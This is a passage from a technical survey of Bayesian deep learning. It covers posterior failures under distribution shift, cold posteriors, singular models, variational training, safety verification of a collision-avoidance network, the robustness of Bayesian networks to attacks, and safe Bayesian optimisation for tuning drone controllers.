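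Now a fault in the camera sets x₂ to 3. The variance of the noise-free output at x₁ = 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 9 = 9.01, and its 95% interval widens from 1 ± 0.2 to 1 ± 5.9, while the mean stays at 1. The wider interval is sensible because the training data contain no evidence about what the pixel does. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates the most probable setting of the weights, called the MAP estimate, which has w₂ = 0 and so ignores the pixel.

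In a neural network, the mean also changes. Suppose the same sum feeds a ReLU, a standard hidden unit that here outputs max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). With the pixel dark, the average output is 1. With the pixel at 3, the unit outputs 0 in 37% of the sampled networks and far too much in others, and the average rises to 1.76. A hundred dark pixels that each rise to 0.3 have the same effect. Later layers then process values unlike any from training. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, if the pixel's value is large enough, the class each sampled network predicts doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

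The problem extends beyond dark pixels. If two inputs are always equal in training, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior. More generally, with independent normal priors on the first layer, the posterior equals the prior in any direction in which the training inputs are constant. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, have this problem with patches of the image.

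The experiments fit this account. On MNIST, adding noise only in the 50 directions where the training images vary least damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the MAP network. With ordinary Gaussian noise, a fully connected network was 70.6% accurate with MAP training, 62.5% with mean-field inference and 43.2% with HMC. All three were around 98% accurate on clean digits.

Mean-field inference does better than HMC here partly because its approximation of the posterior is inaccurate. If the linear model has two inputs that always equal each other, at 1 or −1, the exact posterior variance of w₁ − w₂ is 2, as in the prior. The mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so the difference has a variance of only 0.02, and predictions barely change when a fault makes the inputs differ. For a dark pixel, the mean-field family can represent the posterior exactly, so this protection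 disappears.

### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues propose replacing the usual first-layer prior with a normal distribution with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Directions that never vary in training get a prior variance of only ε. In the linear example, with ε = 0.0001, the interval stays at about 1 ± 0.2 even when the pixel is 3.

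For a convolutional network on MNIST, the covariance prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog and brightness, which shift the whole image, so another prior, designed for these shifts, keeps the sum of each filter's weights small. The covariance prior also did not help overall when ten pixels that revealed the class in training stopped doing so at test time. In the fully connected network, it reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

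A low prior variance assumes that features that never varied in training are irrelevant. This is a good assumption for camera noise, but if a bright pixel belongs to an object the system has never seen, the resulting narrow interval understates the system's uncertainty. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead uses a prior that depends on the new inputs and increases uncertainty for those far from the training data. It reports much better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data.

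More recent comparisons still do not show that better sampling brings robustness. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested networks on inputs from regions absent from the training data. With ReLU units, HMC was more accurate than mean-field inference but became overconfident in wide networks. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine scalable methods for classifying sleep stages and considers the value of approximate Bayesian averaging under shift unsettled.

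### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had raised doubts about Bayesian networks even on familiar data. They raised the posterior to a power:

$$p_T(\theta \mid y) \propto \big[p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

A temperature T of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature concentrates the posterior around the most probable weights, as if each observation counted 1/T times. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, and temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved predictions. A classifier of film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect and found earlier papers that had lowered the temperature with little comment, in one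 case because of a programming mistake.

SafeBayes, the repair for the regression with the wrong noise model, gives the data less weight, whereas a cold posterior gives them more. Either adjustment can be right when the likelihood is wrong. In the earlier example, the analyst assumed too small an error variance and needed a learning rate below 1. If the analyst instead assumes a variance of 4 when the true variance is 1, the correct learning rate is 4, or a temperature of 1/4.

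Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that image classifiers make the second kind of error because people curate their training data. Suppose a data set includes an image only when S labellers independently agree on its class. If the model assigns probability p to a label, all S labellers choose it with probability p^S, so the likelihood should be raised to the power S. The best temperature would then be about 1/S.

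Izmailov and colleagues instead blamed data augmentation, or training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. The copies carry some extra information, but the likelihood counts each image only once. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code, they found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it. In their HMC runs, which used no augmentation, a temperature of 1 was also best for the film reviews.

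This is strong evidence about the CIFAR-10 result, but augmentation still matters. Wenzel and colleagues' single network, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2% accuracy, while HMC reached 89.6% without it. Dropping augmentation to keep a proper likelihood therefore loses more accuracy than exact averaging gains.

The prior may also be at fault. Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights from the standard normal prior and found that a typical ResNet-20 assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. The effect grew with the size of the network, and no choice of prior variance removed it.

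Noci, Roth and colleagues tested all three explanations in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021). Augmentation, artificial curation and a bad prior could each produce the effect alone, though a real curated data set did not show it. They concluded that cold posteriors probably have no single cause and no simple fix. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong model produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it fits even the training data too loosely.

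The approximation method also matters. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers without augmentation, using several approximate methods, four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The choice of prior made little difference. The cold posterior effect was pronounced with mean-field variational inference and varied among the other methods. They cite a finding that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, which a lower temperature would offset. This can happen even when the fit is too narrow for each parameter, as the example with correlation 0.9 showed.

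Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on held-out data before spending much effort on simple priors. This is reasonable advice for prediction, but the tuned posterior no longer has the meaning Bayes' rule gives it. Its reliability depends on the held-out data, which must resemble the data the model is used on.

### Why more data do not produce a normal posterior

Large datasets would fix many of these faults if the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applied. The theorem requires different parameter values to imply different distributions of the data, and the log-likelihood to curve downwards in every direction at the true value. Models that meet such conditions are called regular. Neural networks are called singular because many settings of their weights produce the same function.

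The tiny network from the section on factorised fits multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. If the true product is 1, then (1, 1), (2, ½) and every other pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fit equally well. At (1, 1), the curvature matrix V, with a noise variance of 1 and all inputs at 1, is

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

V has no inverse, so the theorem's limiting covariance, V⁻¹/n, does not exist. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 rather than at one point, and the prior determines how probability spreads along that curve, however large n becomes. The product w₁w₂, and so the prediction, can still become precise. But if the dark pixel lights up, even the prediction remains uncertain, and more images with a black corner will not change that.

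Sumio Watanabe developed a replacement theory using algebraic geometry. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) explains that almost all models with hidden structure are singular, including mixture models. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) gives the main result for the evidence. If L(w₀) is the average log-loss of the best weights on the training data, the negative log evidence is approximately

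$$n L(w_0) + \lambda \log n .$$

In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be smaller. The tiny network has two weights, so λ would be 1 if the model were regular. Because only the product of the weights matters, λ is ½, and with 10,000 observations the complexity penalty is 4.6 nats instead of 9.2. This helps explain how a network with a huge number of weights can avoid a correspondingly large penalty.

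The standard results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and λ is hard to calculate for a large network. The theory describes the evidence and the average prediction error on data from the same source, but it does not restore the guarantee that a 95% credible interval has 95% coverage.

### Variational training of large networks

HMC remains a research tool. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicised use of Bayesian neural networks in industry, and many researchers believed that variational training could not work well for large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) provided good evidence against that belief with an optimiser called IVON.

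IVON fits a mean-field normal distribution, with a mean m and a variance σ² for each weight. At every step, it draws a setting θ from this distribution and computes the gradient g of the average loss there. It then updates a running estimate h of the curvature, using g(θ − m)/σ². For a quadratic loss, the average of this expression is exactly the curvature. IVON moves m downhill by an amount proportional to the gradient divided by the curvature, and sets

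$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(h+\delta)},$$

where N is usually the number of training examples and δ represents the prior. Weights with little effect on the loss therefore keep a wide distribution. The calculation closely resembles Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, and costs almost the same.

Shen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

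| Training method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON, using only the means | 77.3% | 0.035 |
| IVON, averaging 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.022 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the training procedure, since predicting with the means alone achieves it. Averaging mainly improves calibration and requires 64 evaluations of the network per prediction. None of these numbers measures closeness to the exact posterior, which nobody has sampled for networks of this size. IVON also uses the mean-field family, whose predictions were far from HMC's in the smaller experiment.

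Later work has extended the method without changing this picture much. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction that improved the perplexity of a GPT-2 with 125 million weights, but tripling the batch size helped about as much and took the same amount of computation. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) found that training models to answer questions about images took between 0.8% and 4.2% longer with IVON than with AdamW, and the increase was greater for a larger model. Sampling has also advanced. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), Sommer, Diao and colleagues developed a sampler that works with small batches and reduces the bias they cause.

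Much recent work on language models avoids a posterior over all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices on a new task, adding their product BA to W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536. The Bayesian version puts a distribution over A, B or both and averages predictions over samples of the adapter, as described in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for this approach. According to *BaRA* (2026), researchers have fitted this distribution by using a normal approximation around a trained adapter, learning means and variances during fine-tuning, or doing variational inference in an even smaller space. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) uses a more flexible variational family that is not restricted to normal distributions.

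These adapters are singular for the same reason as the tiny network, since doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. Their posterior also treats the original weights as known. If the base model has a fault that the fine-tuning examples never expose, all the sampled adapters may leave it uncorrected, and their agreement would then make the faulty predictions look certain.

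## A Bayesian network for aircraft collision avoidance

Test accuracy, the main measure in the previous section, covers only the inputs in the test set. A system that tells pilots to climb or descend can encounter any combination of positions and speeds, and a single bad answer could cause a collision. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) develops a way to prove a property of a Bayesian neural network for every input in a region, and tests the method on a collision-avoidance network.

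This network takes four numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and scores nine possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The highest-scoring advisory is the recommendation. The network has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 7,200 weights and biases in total. Wicker and colleagues trained it by variational inference, with an independent normal distribution for each weight, and it reached 91% accuracy on test data.

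### Probabilistic safety

Let T be a region of inputs and S a set of safe outputs. A network with fixed weights is safe if every input in T produces an output in S. In a Bayesian network the weights are uncertain, so safety has a probability:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f_w(x) \in S \text{ for every } x \in T\big).$$

Here f_w is the network with weights w, and q is the posterior. A sampled network counts as safe only if it is safe on every input in the region. The definition does not depend on how often each input occurs, so a rare encounter counts as much as a common one.

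P_safe is the posterior probability of the set of all safe weights. Computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic networks, because even deciding whether one fixed setting of the weights is safe is NP-complete. The algorithm therefore finds part of the safe set and adds up its probability, which gives a lower bound on P_safe.

### Boxes of weights

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the fitted posterior.
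2. Build a box around it by giving each weight an interval, wider for weights with a larger posterior variance.
3. Push the input region and the weight box through the network together, layer by layer, to get bounds on every output they can produce.
4. If all outputs within these bounds are safe, keep the box. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat many times, then merge overlapping boxes so that no probability counts twice.
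6. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes. With independent normal weights, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities.

The tiny network from earlier sections, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, is a simple example. Suppose the posterior makes the weights independent, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, and outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 are safe. If both weights lie between 0.85 and 1.15, the output is at least 0.9 × 0.85² = 0.65 and at most 1.1 × 1.15² = 1.45. Every network in this box is therefore safe, and the box contains 75% of the posterior probability, so P_safe is at least 0.75. Its true value is about 0.99, so the bound from this one box is valid but loose.

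This calculation uses interval bounds, which are fast but ignore the relationships between units. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but interval bounds only show that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep each unit between two linear functions of the input and weights, so the two copies cancel. Products of an uncertain weight w and an uncertain activation z are not linear, but they have linear bounds. If w_L and z_L are the lowest possible values, then (w − w_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative, and so

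$$wz \ge w_L z + w z_L - w_L z_L .$$

Wicker and colleagues checked four properties of the collision-avoidance network. The first two require it to recommend a descent, or a climb, throughout a region where that is the right advice. The other two require it never to recommend a descent, or a climb, in a region where that maneuver would be dangerous.

| Property | Samples | Interval bound on P_safe | Time | Linear bound on P_safe | Time |
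|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| Always climb | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never descend | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never climb | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

A bound of 0.98 means that networks with at least 98% of the posterior probability give the right advice throughout the region, not that the advice is wrong in 2% of encounters. The remaining networks may include safe ones that the algorithm failed to prove safe.

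The result applies to individual sampled networks, whereas a Bayesian usually averages the predictions of many. Suppose 98% of the sampled networks give "descend" a probability of 0.12 and each of the eight other advisories 0.11, while the remaining 2% give "climb" a probability of 1. "Climb" then has the highest average probability, although 98% of the networks rank "descend" first. *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) therefore treats the safety of the final decision as a separate property that needs its own bounds.

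### The cost of many weights

The probability of a box falls quickly as the number of weights grows, because each weight has a small chance of falling outside its interval. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the example of a network with 1,000 weights, where a box that extends three standard deviations on either side of every mean contains less than 8% of the posterior. For the collision-avoidance network, which has 7,200 weights, such a box would contain about four billionths of the posterior. To contain 97%, it would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations in each direction. Batten and colleagues note that adding more boxes can't solve this problem, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

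Their remedy is to let each box grow until the proof fails, instead of fixing its size in advance. In the tiny network, a box centred on the means can grow to 1.68 standard deviations on each side, where it contains 82% of the posterior. A second version uses gradients to extend the box further in directions that move the output away from the unsafe limit. The weights in the tiny network can fall by 2.55 standard deviations before the output becomes too low, so stretching the box downwards raises the bound to 90%.

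Batten and colleagues also found an error in the 2020 paper's official code that affected the computed bounds. They corrected it and repeated the experiments on the MNIST digits. In these experiments, an output is safe if it keeps the digit's class unchanged when every pixel can change by up to a given amount. The table shows the average certified probability when both methods use the same number of bound calculations.

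| Hidden layers | Largest pixel change | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 of 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 of 512 units | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 of 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level in an ordinary image. The 2020 paper concluded that its method could certify networks with millions of weights, but the corrected results make that claim look optimistic. With two layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.9 million weights, neither method certified anything. Batten and colleagues did not repeat the collision-avoidance experiment, so the bounds in the earlier table need rechecking too.

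### Checking sampled networks instead

A year before the box method, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had proposed estimating the safe fraction by sampling. Their method draws networks from the posterior, runs an ordinary verification program on each one, and counts how many are safe. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for an error of at most θ, except with probability γ:

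$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, this requires 738 samples. The number does not depend on how many weights the network has, so sampling avoids the problem of vanishing boxes. If all 738 networks are safe, a direct calculation gives the stronger conclusion that P_safe is at least 99.6%, with 95% confidence.

Each sampled network still needs its own proof that it is safe on the whole region, and these proofs take the most computation. Cardelli and colleagues therefore stopped sampling as soon as their estimate was precise enough. They accepted an error of 0.075 with 92.5% confidence, which requires at most 292 samples, or at most 181 once it is clear that the probability is above 0.9.

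The verification program still limited what they could prove. On images of ones and sevens, they let only a small part of each image vary. For the full set of digits and for traffic signs, they replaced the proof with known attack algorithms, which search for an input that changes the network's answer. A sampled network may still be unsafe even if such an attack fails, so those results only estimate resistance to the particular attacks used.

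A correct run of the box method always gives a valid lower bound, though the bound may be too low to be useful. Sampling usually gives a much more precise answer, but it has a small chance of being wrong by more than the stated error.

### A valid proof about the wrong posterior

Both methods certify the posterior they are given. For the collision-avoidance network, this is the variational approximation, and the proof does not compare it with the exact posterior. Mean-field fits often make each weight's distribution too narrow, which also makes certification easier.

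Suppose the exact posterior in the tiny network has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each weight, but the fitted posterior has 0.05. The box from 0.85 to 1.15 then contains 99.5% of the fitted posterior, so the algorithm certifies a P_safe of at least 0.995. The proof is correct for the fitted posterior, but only about 85% of networks drawn from the exact posterior are safe.

Very narrow posteriors occur in practice. Batten and colleagues report that the weights of the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper had standard deviations of around 0.00001, so the sampled networks were almost identical. Certifying such a narrow posterior gives little information about the uncertainty that a Bayesian method is supposed to capture. Batten and colleagues trained two more networks with larger standard deviations, of around 0.001.

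Cardelli and colleagues found that the choice of approximation made a large difference to estimated safety, even in a simple network. They compared HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a posterior by randomly switching off units. Under HMC and variational inference, the estimate changed gradually as the input region grew, but under dropout it jumped almost directly from 1 to 0, as if the weights were fixed. The three methods had similar test accuracy, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

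Wicker and colleagues point out that their algorithm can use other posteriors, including one sampled by HMC. The algorithm must then estimate the probability of each box by sampling, so the bound is no longer certain. The questions about the prior and likelihood remain open even with a better posterior.

### Does averaging protect against attacks?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Many attacks find one by following the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that Bayesian averaging itself protects against these attacks, because the gradients of the sampled networks cancel out.

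The dark pixel from the previous section illustrates the argument of Carbone and colleagues. The posterior for the pixel's weight is the same as the prior, which is symmetric around zero. Making the pixel a little brighter therefore raises the output of half the sampled networks and lowers the output of the other half, and the average gradient is zero. Carbone and colleagues prove a more general result for networks that have unlimited training data and enough weights to fit any function. Every sampled network then fits the data perfectly, so the loss can only vary in directions in which the data never vary. For every network with a gradient in such a direction, there is an equally probable one with the opposite gradient, so the average is again zero.

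The theorem also assumes the exact posterior, complete training and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that real networks don't meet these conditions, but expected much of the protection to remain. Their experiments on MNIST and images of clothing seemed to confirm this. A longer version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reported that Bayesian networks were also much more robust to attacks that don't use gradients.

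A zero gradient at the original input is weak protection because it rules out only a first-order effect. In the earlier ReLU example, the average output has a zero gradient when the pixel is dark but rises once the pixel is bright enough.

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined the experiments and found coding errors that had made the attacks much too weak. Correcting the errors reduced an HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under one standard attack from the reported 97% to about 2%. They also trained their own networks with HMC and three approximate methods, and found no significant difference in robustness between these and ordinary networks. The networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal attacks either, because it could be lower for attacked images than for clean ones.

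This evidence is much stronger than the original experiments, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, while an attack may fail only because it was poorly designed. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but its conditions are too far from practice to support the claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust.

Training directly for robustness has worked better. Wicker's thesis modifies the likelihood to favor weights that still give the right answer under the worst small change to each input. When training used interval bounds to find that worst case, up to 75% of MNIST images were correctly classified and certified for pixel changes of 0.1. The best figure for CIFAR-10 was about 50%, for changes of 1/255.

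### Larger networks

Later work on Bayesian networks has mostly expanded the range of properties researchers can certify. According to Batten and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up by Wicker and co-authors, added upper bounds on P_safe. A low upper bound shows that a network is unsafe, which a low lower bound cannot do. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies a related idea to variational autoencoders, which encode data as random variables.

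Verification of ordinary networks has reached larger models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list test problems whose networks have up to 138 million parameters, though the tools can't necessarily prove much about every network listed. The overview includes no Bayesian networks. The competition runs many tools on the same problems and heavily penalises wrong answers, which helps expose coding errors like the one Batten and colleagues found.

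The sampling approach can use these tools directly, but it has to run them once for every sampled network. The 2026 competition included collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters, nearly twice as many as the Bayesian network has. The competition allowed six hours for 186 problems, or about two minutes each. If every check took that long, verifying one property for 738 sampled networks would take about a day.

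## Tuning a machine with Gaussian processes under a safety limit

The proofs in the previous section concerned a finished network, but when a machine learns by acting, each trial it learns from can also cause damage. Engineers face this problem when they tune a controller, the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands. A drone's controller might have two adjustable numbers, called gains, and some pairs of gains make the drone unstable. Without an accurate model of the drone, the only way to find out how well a pair works is to fly the drone with it.

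Bayesian optimisation picks the settings for one trial at a time, using a model of how the settings affect performance, and updates the model after each trial. It often picks settings about which little is known, and these can be dangerous. Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a limit that no trial may cross.

### A distribution over functions

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a prior over functions. It treats the values of an unknown function f at any finite set of settings as jointly normal. A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at settings x and x′. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length-scale. Values at settings much closer than ℓ are almost equal, while those at settings several length-scales apart are almost independent.

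Suppose that the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and ℓ is 1. We try one setting and measure a value of 1, with a noise variance of 0.01. At a setting whose kernel value with the tested one is k, the posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{k}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1.01}.$$

At a distance of 0.4, the prediction is 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.40. At a distance of 2, it is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost the same as before the measurement. With more measurements, the calculation uses a matrix of kernel values for every pair of tested settings.

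### The SafeOpt rule

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. The user supplies a safety limit h and at least one setting known to be safe. In its simplest form, the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. For every setting on a grid, compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ.
2. Treat a setting as safe if its lower bound is at least h.
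3. Among the safe settings, keep those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe.
4. Try the most uncertain of these and update the Gaussian process.

The confidence multiplier β controls how cautious the algorithm is. In the example above, with a limit of 0 and β = 2, the algorithm may try settings up to 0.46 away from the tested one. A good result there would let it go further.

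The original version of step 2 also uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much f can change per unit of distance. A setting then counts as safe if it is close enough to a known safe setting that f cannot fall to h in between. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below the limit, whereas an ordinary Bayesian optimiser soon did.

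### Thirty flights and a crash

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, reported the first use of the method on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone (the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0). In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The program chose from 10,000 pairs of gains, including some certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable but poor pair, and the safety limit was meant to exclude pairs that performed significantly worse.

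After 30 trials, the program had found gains that made the drone move quickly and smoothly, and no trial had crossed the limit. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have started with the most uncertain pair of gains, which makes the drone unstable. This is a good demonstration, but 30 trials are too few to show that the risk is low. If the trials were independent and equally risky, 30 without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 9.5% per trial.

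In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a more sophisticated controller and showed that safety depends on which limits are set. When they defined safety only by the drone's average position error, the program moved towards aggressive settings that amplified measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. They then added a second limit, of 0.5 radians per second, on how fast the drone could rotate. A Gaussian process predicted this quantity too, and the program stopped exploring before it crossed either limit. In later flights around a circle, the program used data from slow flights to choose safe settings for faster ones, raising the speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second.

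A theorem about f protects only against dangers that f measures. A crash was possible even when the position error was small, so predicting that error perfectly would not have made the first version safe.

### The theorem and its price

SafeOpt's guarantee covers the whole run: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial is unsafe. This follows if the band from μ − βσ to μ + βσ contains f at every setting and after every trial, because a setting whose lower bound is above the limit must then be safe. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that the band does so, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

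$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- B is an upper bound on the norm of f, a measure of its size and roughness in a space of functions that the kernel defines.
- R is the scale of the measurement noise. Noise that always stays within ±R qualifies, as does normal noise with standard deviation R.
- γ is the most information, in nats, that the measurements so far could have provided about f.
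- δ is the allowed probability of failure over the whole run.

The theorem also assumes that the prior variance is at most 1 at every setting. With B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 2 + 0.1 × √31.2, or about 2.6. Doubling B raises it to about 4.6. Reducing the allowed failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 0.15 to β, but the lower probability is guaranteed only if B is right.

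This is a guarantee of coverage in the sense of the first section. The function f is fixed and the probability comes from the noise, so f need not be a typical draw from the prior. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe the Gaussian process as "only an aid to algorithm design". The guarantee relies on the bound on the norm, whereas other Bayesian guarantees rely on a true prior.

The formula has a further cost. The program must compute σ as if the noise variance were at least 1, however small the real noise is, so a single measurement reduces the standard deviation at that setting only from 1 to 0.71. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss sharper versions that a program can calculate from the data. For an assumed noise variance λ of at most 1, one of them is

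$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested settings and I is the identity matrix. In the example with one measurement, take R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. If B is 2, then β is 5.7 and the program may move only 0.14 from the tested setting, instead of 0.46 with β = 2. If B is 4, it may move 0.08. If B is 10, the lower bound is below the limit even at the tested setting, so the program must repeat the measurement before it can go anywhere.

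### What a convenient constant does

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants set β to a convenient value, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, instead of deriving it from theory. Berkenkamp's drone experiments used 2. The early formulas gave values too conservative to be useful. With B = 2, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives a multiplier of nearly 1,000 on the tenth trial.

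Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig acknowledge that a constant β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. If the Gaussian process is an accurate prior for f, a setting whose lower bound at β = 2 is exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have a 50% chance of including at least one that is unsafe. Most trials are not so close to the limit, but the algorithm deliberately explores the edge of the safe region.

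To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a known norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one of them, with new noise each time. Unsafe trials occurred in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with the theoretical β and the correct norm. When the theoretical formula used a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, 1,338 runs included an unsafe trial, although at δ = 0.01 there should have been about 100 at most.

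These counts match those for the worst of the 100 functions in their larger comparison, summarised below. LoSBO is their alternative algorithm. Performance is how far the best setting found lies above the limit, as a share of the largest possible distance.

| Method | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Runs that never started | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 28.6% | 3.95% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
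| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 13.4% | 0.86% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

On average, β = 2 looks fairly safe, which may explain its success in practice. But the risk varies greatly between functions, and a user can't tell in advance whether theirs is a risky one. Choosing a very large B to be careful can keep a run from starting, as happened in about two thirds of the runs with B at twice the true norm. The kernel must also fit, even if B is correct. In another experiment, SafeOpt became unsafe when the length-scale was four times too long.

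### Why nobody knows B

The norm is precisely defined, but it does not correspond to anything an engineer normally knows about a machine. For the kernel above with length-scale 1, a smooth bump exp(−x²/2w²), with height 1 and width w, has squared norm w²/√(2w² − 1). The norm is 1 at w = 1 and 2.4 at w = 0.71. At w = 0.70 it is infinite, so the theorem no longer applies. The last two bumps would look almost identical on a plot, and their steepest slopes differ by less than 2%.

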